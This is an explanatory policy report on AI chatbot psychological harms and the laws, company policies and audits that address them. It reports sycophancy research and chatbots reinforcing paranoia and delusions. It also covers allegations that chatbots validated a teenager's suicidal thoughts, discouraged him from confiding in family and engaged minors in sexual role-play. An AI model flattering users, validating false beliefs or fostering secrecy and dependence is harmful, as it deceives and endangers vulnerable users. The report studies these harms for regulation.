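# Governing the psychological risks of AI chatbots: regulation, company policy and independent audits

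## Background: how chatbots can harm users psychologically, and who can act

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use chatbots to write code and plan holidays, and many also use them to talk about their marriages, their loneliness or their wish to die. Lawmakers, companies and outside auditors are now trying to prevent these conversations from causing psychological harm. Most of their rules date from 2025 or later, and the evidence behind them is about as recent.

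A companion chatbot, as California law defines it, gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Replika and Character.AI are marketed this way. Companies offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, but users may also treat them as confidants. *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a children's safety bill for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, classes ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companions because they use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. A chatbot's operator is whoever makes it available to users and therefore carries the legal duties.

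### Why chatbots agree with people

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, which makes it fluent. They then adjust it to be useful. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies, and developers train the model to favor the kinds of reply that scored highly.

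A score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Raters, like everyone else, favour information that confirms what they already believe and reasoning that leads to comfortable conclusions. A model tuned to earn a thumbs-up can therefore drift away from accuracy and from the user's long-term good, which Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call proxy failure in *Technological folie à deux*. This drift is known as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It can develop without anyone intending it. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to give more empathetic replies also made them more likely to validate false beliefs and promote conspiracy theories.

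Long conversations and memory make this worse. At each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far and adapts its reply to it, so a suspicion the user voiced an hour ago can influence the next answer. Persistent conversational memory, the use of earlier conversations in later ones, extends this influence across days. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality. In most of the study's groups of conversations, the potential for distortion grew as the exchange went on, and users often sought out the validation and built on it.

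### What agreement does to ordinary users

The most careful measurement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). They tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed, excluding replies that took no side.

- On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more.
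- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had voted that they did, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, including deception, forgery and self-harm, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The most widely repeated figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The California committee's analysis wrongly applies it to deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) says it covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts. The 47% for harmful acts had no human comparison. Because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by construction, a percentage increase cannot be calculated for them, so the 49% looks like an average of two gaps in percentage points.

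Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma and read either an endorsing or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Agreeing replies made people feel more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chat. They also made people less willing to apologise or mend things, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Neither the warmth of the tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person significantly changed either outcome.

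The live-chat effects are the most trustworthy, but they are modest. They come from a single sitting and concern stated intentions, and the design had no neutral condition. Nobody measured delusions or suicidal thinking. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more inclined to return, yet they judged both kinds of model equally objective. This should concern market leaders and their imitators alike, because a company that tunes its product on ratings or return visits will tend to make it more sycophantic.

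### The feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues, who are psychiatrists and AI researchers, examine what happens when a vulnerable user keeps talking to a chatbot. Suppose someone suspects that their coworkers are shutting them out. The chatbot validates the suspicion in the same confident tone it uses for everything. The user takes this as outside confirmation and returns with a stronger version, which enters the conversation history and shapes the next reply. Meanwhile, the chatbot comes to feel like a companion, and the user sees less of the people who might have disagreed. The paper's title refers to folie à deux, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce.

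Some users are at greater risk than others. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a partner that cannot reject them, and isolated people tend to talk to chatbots for longer.

To test the mechanism, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on both sides. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, who worried about not being invited to lunch. Another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and a third scored each message for paranoia. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. This is decent evidence about GPT-4o-mini but, as the researchers acknowledge, very little evidence about people. Some of the simulated chatbots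 also had instructions to reinforce the paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) give a similar account, in which the user's vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and hallucination (plausible falsehoods in the output). They also call their account provisional.

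### The harms that rules address

Laws and company policies aim mainly at five harms.

- Encouragement of self-harm covers replies that validate a wish to die, discourage the user from telling anyone, or supply information that makes an attempt easier.
- Reinforcement of delusions means confirming false beliefs that a user holds against the evidence. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who asked a chatbot about past lives and got replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. In a *JAMA Psychiatry* study that Psychiatric News summarises, Elaine Shen and colleagues found that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate replies to psychotic prompts at a rate they considered clinically unacceptable.
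- Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that displaces other relationships or is hard for the user to reduce. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities and found that trouble with self-regulation, including dependency and relapse, was the most common kind of complaint. One of the two forums exists for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so the posts describe the experience well and cannot measure how common it is.
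- Sexual or romantic exchanges with children include role-play. Parents' reports that 42 state attorneys general passed to AI companies in December 2025 describe chatbots with adult personas that courted children and told them to keep it secret.
- Failure to respond to a crisis is a harm of omission: a user writes of suicide and the conversation simply carries on. A crisis protocol, the operator's written procedure for detecting and answering such users, is the usual remedy.

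Two deaths did much to bring these harms to legislators' attention, and each family alleges several of them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother alleges that he became dependent on one of them, that it drew him into romantic and sexual exchanges, and that the service did not direct him to help when he wrote about suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises allegations that, over several months, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. Setzer used a companion product but Raine used a general-purpose one, so a rule limited to products sold as companions would not have covered Raine's case. Both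 families sued, and both companies later announced new protections for minors.

### How many people, and why the counts do not show cause

The best-known numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of users who show signs of trouble each week. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) converted two of the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time. The same calculation converts the third percentage.

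| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. It warns that the categories overlap, that its methods may change, and that the detector produces false positives, which matter a great deal for rare conditions. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a psychotic crisis, and the detector catches that person but wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. It will then flag about ten healthy people for every real case.

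Later figures come from hospitals. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, which contained more than ten million notes, according to PsyPost. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, mostly by worsening delusions. The team believes the true number is much higher, Neuroscience News reports, which is plausible because such a search finds only what clinicians wrote down. In October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar review at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. "AI psychosis" is the informal label for psychotic symptoms that emerge or worsen with chatbot use. The researchers found it in a small fraction of patients, and 61% of the cases were first episodes, according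 to *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026).

None of these counts shows that chatbots caused the symptoms. Among 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in any week, and OpenAI's percentages can't show whether ChatGPT harmed them, helped them or made no difference. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The Vanderbilt finding on first episodes has the same weakness, because heavy use and first episodes would coincide to some extent even if neither affected the other. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data from the research organisation RAND in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and those are the peak years for the onset of psychosis.

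Causes are just as hard to establish in individual cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but a substance had induced the mania. The girl in Aquilina's report had thousands of messages on her phone going back three months, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. Better evidence would require comparing chat logs with medical histories to see which changed first. Teams at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford plan such a study, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

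Regulators do not always need proof that chatbots cause mental illness before they act. A reply that tells a frightened person their thoughts are being stolen is bad whether or not it started the illness. But the size of the problem, and therefore how much restriction it justifies, depends on whether chatbots cause illness.

### What users gain

Restricting chatbots has a downside because many users report that chatbots help them. The research that the California committee quotes lists comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement as benefits, and finds that companion chatbots often supplement human relationships rather than replace them. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which users reported greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and they note that many people face long waits for therapy. They also cite work by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and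 dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed recent research and likewise found support and stress reduction alongside dependency. Blanket restrictions are hard to justify because the people who benefit most from chatbots may also be those most at risk.

### Who can act

Laws can bind every operator that serves users in a jurisdiction, including those that would rather do nothing, and can impose penalties or let injured people sue. They work best against failures an outsider can recognise, such as a missing crisis protocol or sexual material sent to a child. It is much harder to write a law against chatbots being too agreeable.

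Company policy can change a chatbot's behaviour directly. Only developers can change what raters reward, how the model answers a delusional user or how much it remembers, and they can make or reverse these changes within weeks. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will curb sycophancy, because users prefer it.

In an independent audit, a qualified outside party examines an operator's product, controls or compliance against stated criteria. An auditor may check whether required procedures exist and staff follow them, or measure what the chatbot says in test conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require such conversation tests before a model's release. The June 25, 2026 draft of California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, provided for annual audits, with confidential reports to the state attorney general. Auditors cannot repair a product themselves, so their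 influence depends on the access they get, the criteria they apply, and whether a regulator or the company acts on the findings.

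## Choosing the kind of rule: bans, required safeguards or general safety law

A legislature can try to prevent these harms by banning chatbots that might cause them, by requiring operators to build in specific safeguards, or by relying on general laws about manipulation, online content or personal data. The choice determines who bears the risk of harm. A strict ban can make an operator liable simply because its product was able to do harm, while an operator that took every step on a list of required safeguards may have broken no law, even if a child was hurt.

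### Banning what could foreseeably do harm

California came close to a ban in 2025. Under AB 1064, operators could not have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of the bill and its veto, lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
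- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult
- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of these protections

The bill covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship. Until the end of 2026 it would have protected only users whom the operator actually knew to be children. After that, operators would have had to treat users as children unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

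The word "capable" is the problem, because language models generate words by probability, so almost any model can produce almost any reply if enough people talk to it for long enough. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that general-purpose chatbots could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18. It gave the example of weight-loss tips, which might help one teenager but encourage another's eating disorder. The operator would be liable even if the user had never mentioned the disorder.

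Governor Gavin Newsom agreed, writing in his veto message of October 13, 2025, that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. Lima-Strong (2025) notes in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that industry groups had been making the same criticism in advertisements, op-eds and letters. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, blames the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign.

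The industry's objection was sound, though it may have been overstated. The word "foreseeably" would have let courts excuse replies that no one could have predicted, and the state Senate had already narrowed the bill. But the test depended on what a chatbot could do rather than on how hard its operator had tried to prevent it, and a cautious company might well have excluded teenagers rather than wait to see how courts would interpret it. A Connecticut law that takes effect in 2027 may settle the argument. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of the harmful interactions listed in the law (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

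New York's S9051 bans features instead of whole products. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. Several match AB 1064's list, such as promoting self-harm, producing sexual material and discouraging a child from seeking help. Others involve imitating a person. With a minor, the chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It also may not use health information or "matters personal to the user" that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

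The law applies to operators of almost any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation, except workplace systems and tools that cannot go beyond a narrow purpose such as customer service. Operators may provide the banned features only to users they have determined are adults by an approved method, so an adult who skips the age check must get the children's version. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to this requirement in an earlier version of the bill and warned that poorer students, who may use chatbots in place of private tutors, would lose most if operators withdrew the chatbots.

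Some of the banned features are ordinary parts of a useful conversation. Read literally, the law stops a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two essay openings it prefers, or from remembering the next day that he is nervous about an exam. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state attorney general can issue regulations, which may resolve some of this uncertainty.

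Legislators weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. The January version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured users sue, with a presumption that a chatbot which encouraged self-harm had contributed to the injury. The final law drops both provisions, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. But it is stricter on flattery, covering all flattery rather than only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

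### Requiring listed safeguards

On the day he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom signed SB 243, which allows companion chatbots but requires operators to provide safeguards. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and they must maintain and publish a crisis protocol. For users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

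SB 243 was a compromise that left many child-safety groups unhappy. Lima-Strong reports that some trade groups came to support it as the milder alternative to AB 1064, while Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support shortly before SB 243 passed because they thought negotiations had weakened it.

Most other states that have acted chose the same form. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve states require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All the laws except Rhode Island's law and New York's earlier law add duties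 towards minors, usually "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement. In most states these duties apply only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

Required safeguards are easier to comply with than a ban and easier for a regulator to check, but an operator can meet them and still have a harmful product. SB 243, for example, has no rule against a chatbot validating a user's delusion. A requirement to take "reasonable measures" means little until someone defines the term. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that would make reasonableness depend on which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the operator had tested and monitored its product and fixed the problems it found. Colorado was the only one of the twelve states with such guidance.

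Another weakness is inconsistency. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. The bills' definitions differ so much that similar products may face different duties in neighbouring states. Congress could override many of these laws but has not. Nine of the twelve laws have yet to take effect, so it is too early to know whether this approach reduces harm.

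### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

Newsom promised a new children's bill for 2026 in his veto message, but the first proposal came from outside the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had each drafted a California ballot measure, and in January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described it as the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. The alliance was unlikely because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill a few months earlier (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*).

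In March, a coalition of other advocates, including the privacy group EPIC, urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure (EPIC, 2026). The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them. The sponsors halted the measure, and legislators built on its framework in SB 1119 and a parallel bill. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

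SB 1119 repeats much of AB 1064's list of harmful behaviour, but requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent it rather than to offer a chatbot that is incapable of it. The list covers fourteen kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattery out of proportion to the context. This change answers the main objection to AB 1064, because an operator that tests and repairs its product has a defence if the chatbot still gives a bad reply.

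The rest of the law sets requirements for a chatbot's design and use. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Before it releases or substantially changes a chatbot, it must assess the risk to children of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. It must also have a crisis protocol for children. Children's default settings must turn off persistent conversational memory and push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the law gives operators some discretion over memory for users aged 16 and 17. Operators must also publish a child safety policy, accept incident reports from third parties, and pay for independent audits.

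The duties arrive in stages:

- On January 1, 2027, the law takes effect.
- On July 1, 2027, the duties on risk assessment, crisis response, default settings, chatbot behaviour and advertising begin.
- By January 1, 2028, the attorney general must open a public channel for complaints.
- By January 1, 2029, operators must have had their first audit, although those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

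Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings, the list of behaviours and some related duties.

Because Adam's Law takes effect in stages, it may leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and nothing in the text delays the deletion beyond January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements begin six months later. Unless another statute covers the interval, the three-hour reminders and the specific duty on sexual material will lapse during those months.

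A more lasting weakness is that operators can avoid most of the law by excluding minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age requirement and publish how it does so. For a company with few young users, that may be cheaper than complying with the rest of the law. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might have cut teenagers off from chatbots, and the law he signed could do the same on a smaller scale.

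### Banning manipulation in general

The European Union's main rule on the subject, Article 5 of its AI Act, bans certain manipulative uses of AI in any product and for users of any age, without mentioning companionship. It binds both the companies that put a system on the market and those that use it. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

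To use the ban in Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Wiggin quotes, a regulator must show that a system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It must also show that the objective or effect of those techniques is to distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, again with the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. Because an effect is enough, a company cannot avoid the ban merely by showing that it never meant to change anyone's behaviour.

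The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these terms but are not binding. They count psychological harm as significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the factors they list, which include severity, cumulative effects, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. "Lawful persuasion" remains legal, and DLA Piper (2025) describes it as an appeal to reason and emotions that also explains the system's objectives and functioning.

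Article 5 might cover a companion app that plays on a lonely user's fear of abandonment to keep them from leaving, if serious harm was likely. It is poorly suited to ordinary sycophancy. Developers rarely set out to build a flattering model, so a company could argue that the flattery is not a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The harm must also be significant, and the reluctance to make amends that Cheng and colleagues measured would hardly qualify. A suicide or a psychotic episode clearly would, but the regulator would have to show that the chatbot contributed to it, or at least that such harm was reasonably likely.

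EU legislators have since changed other parts of the Act. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It also banned apps that create fake nude images, starting December 2, 2026. Legislators could add a specific ban on harmful companion features in the same way if they decided the general ban was too hard to use.

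### Using online safety and data protection law

Regulators in other countries have started with existing laws. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of an age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had no valid legal basis for using the data. The case shows that a regulator can act quickly when it does not need a new law. But data protection law governs how companies handle personal information, and a chatbot with a clear privacy notice and a working age check can still reinforce a user's delusions.

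Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written for social media and search engines. Ofcom, which enforces it, told companies in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with one another, and chatbots that search several websites. The Act as passed did not cover private conversations with other chatbots. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not flattery or emotional dependence, which are legal.

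Australia adapted its online safety law in more detail. In September 2025, its eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots. Since March 2026, operators have had to keep children out of conversations that are sexual or that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check users' ages where a chatbot can produce such material. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The codes are easier to apply to chatbots than the British Act because they mention chatbots explicitly. But they too deal mainly with harmful content, so they may not cover a chatbot that gradually displaces a teenager's friends without producing such content.

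### Setting detailed standards by regulation

China has a national regulation specifically for emotional chatbots. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). California took almost a year after the veto of AB 1064 to produce a replacement, and most of that replacement is still not in force.

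China's Measures apply to providers of AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, classes Article 10 as a design requirement and Article 12 as a requirement to identify users. Providers that fail to comply are liable.

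China's earlier rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*. The Measures respond to regulators' later concerns about dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people. The American debate is overwhelmingly about minors, with almost no attention to older people.

A detailed regulation can cover design as well as content, and officials can revise it faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But it gives those officials wide discretion. The phrase "extreme emotional responses" is at least as vague as anything in New York's law. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) notes that the Measures also aim to protect national security. The agency that leads on them also polices political speech online. A cautious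 provider may respond by blocking every sensitive subject, including the distress a user most needs to talk about.

### How broad the rule should be

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for narrow rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation. But she thinks legislators are copying a failed approach to regulating social media, with age checks for everyone, content restrictions and bans. She argues that these measures inconvenience adults, force companies to collect more personal data, and cut children off from useful tools.

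Ambrose instead wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that parents can switch on once per device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. She also favours better parental controls, research funding, standards for AI that offers professional services, and specific rules for conversations about suicide. She opposes mandatory time limits and advises policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy".

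Child-safety groups reply that the danger comes from the product's design. Common Sense Media and its allies argued in support of AB 1064 that companies deliberately simulate intimacy and exploit children's need for attachment, so a warning or a hotline number does not address the cause. By their figures, nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion by May 2025, and about a third of users reported bad experiences. They also pointed out that general-purpose products have features typical of companions. In New York, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reports that more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners endorsed S9051. It praised the bill because the industry had not written it.

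Ambrose is right that families differ and that universal age checks reduce privacy. But her remedy depends heavily on parents, and an opt-in flag does not help a child whose parents never switch it on. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make her advice on sycophancy harder to accept.

The advocates group together features for which the strength of the evidence varies widely. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that tells a child to keep secrets from her parents or encourages self-harm, and banning such replies takes nothing useful away from users. Opinions, memory and mild praise, by contrast, may foster dependence in some children, but they also make a chatbot more useful, and nobody has shown that removing them prevents serious harm. Adam's Law reflects this difference better than S9051 does, because it restricts memory through default settings and prohibits only disproportionate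 flattery.

### One chatbot under each rule

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot can search the web and remembers past conversations, and its operator does not check users' ages. A lonely 15-year-old talks to it for three hours every night. It praises her constantly, calls itself her closest friend and advises her not to tell her parents how low she feels. She never mentions suicide. The table assumes that each rule is fully in force and applies where she lives.

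| Rule | What the operator would have to do | Where the rule could fail her |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Keep the chatbot from her unless it could not foreseeably discourage her from seeking help or put validation ahead of her safety | The operator might exclude all teenagers |
| New York's S9051 | Remove the flattery, the claim of friendship, the advice to keep quiet and the memory of personal matters, for her and for every user not shown to be an adult | Unclear limits; she cannot sue under it |
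| California's SB 243, as first enacted | Maintain a crisis protocol; give break reminders only if it knows she is a minor | The praise and the advice to keep quiet are lawful |
| Adam's Law | Establish her age or treat her as a child; assess the risks; switch memory off by default; stop her at two hours a day; take reasonable measures against all three behaviours | "Reasonable" is untested; the operator may exclude her |
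| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Stop if the chatbot manipulates her or exploits her age in a way likely to cause significant harm | Harm and manipulation are hard to prove |
| UK Online Safety Act | Protect her from illegal content and from material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders, where its search function brings it under the Act | Flattery and dependence fall outside it |
| Australia's codes | Check her age if the chatbot can produce sexual or self-harm material, and keep her from it | Her conversations may contain none |
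| Data protection law, as Italy applied it | Have a lawful basis for using her data, explain that use and check her age | It does not govern the replies |
| China's Interim Measures | Identify users and block content that could promote harmful habits or trigger extreme emotional responses in minors | Officials decide what the terms mean |

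## Deciding which products and which users are covered

Each of these laws protects the 15-year-old only if its definitions cover the chatbot she uses and its age rules apply to her. An operator outside the definitions does not have to follow the rest of the law. In many states, most of the law also does not apply if the operator has no reason to know that she is a child.

### What makes a chatbot a companion in California

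SB 243 and Adam's Law share one definition, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* reproduces. A companion chatbot is an AI system that meets four conditions:

- It has a natural language interface.
- It gives "adaptive, human-like responses".
- It is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features.
- It is able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

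Almost any product built on a language model meets the first two conditions. The statute doesn't define "social needs", but the word "capable" makes that condition easy to meet as well. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion, and expects more products to qualify as they improve. A broad reading of "capable" does less damage in this statute, where it determines only who has to comply, than in AB 1064, where it could have made operators liable for almost any bad reply.

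The condition about relationships is less clear, because an "interaction" could be a single message or a whole session. ZwillGen, another law firm, reads SB 243 as probably covering any human-like chatbot that can hold a conversation over several turns. Eichen and Leong, writing about Adam's Law for the same firm, refer instead to the ability to recall a user's past interactions. If they are right, an operator could escape the law by removing memory between sessions, even if users spent six hours in a single conversation. New York's 2025 companion law has a narrower definition. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that it mentions retaining user history and sending unsolicited prompts, which California's does not.

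California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance or productivity work. General-purpose chatbots remain covered because people confide in them as well as using them for work. The law also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

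Adam's Law also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational settings, and employers that provide one only to their staff. It does not exempt high schools. The law therefore protects a 17-year-old college student when she uses a chatbot on her own phone, but not when she uses a similar one provided by her college.

### Laws that look at purpose

Colorado starts with a wider definition and narrows it through exemptions. Its Chatbot Safety Act covers publicly available bots that simulate human conversation, as do the laws in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, according to Tobey and colleagues. The law firm Seyfarth says the Colorado act is aimed at general-purpose services for consumers. The exemptions depend largely on what a product is for and how its operator sells it.

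The Colorado attorney general's draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), explain how officials would decide whether a product is exempt. For the business-tool exemption, officials would consider whether any consumer can use the product, whether the operator markets it mainly to businesses, and whether business functions shaped its design. Other exemptions depend on whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship" or to encourage emotional dependence. Evidence of such a design would include custom names and avatars, memory of past conversations, and training that "failed to address sycophantic behavior".

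That last factor greatly stretches the idea of purpose, because a company can fail to address sycophancy unintentionally. Officials would also consider whether the operator tests its safeguards against dependence and fixes the weaknesses it finds. An operator's safety record would therefore help determine whether the safety law applied to it. This rewards good conduct, but it makes coverage hard to predict before a product has a record.

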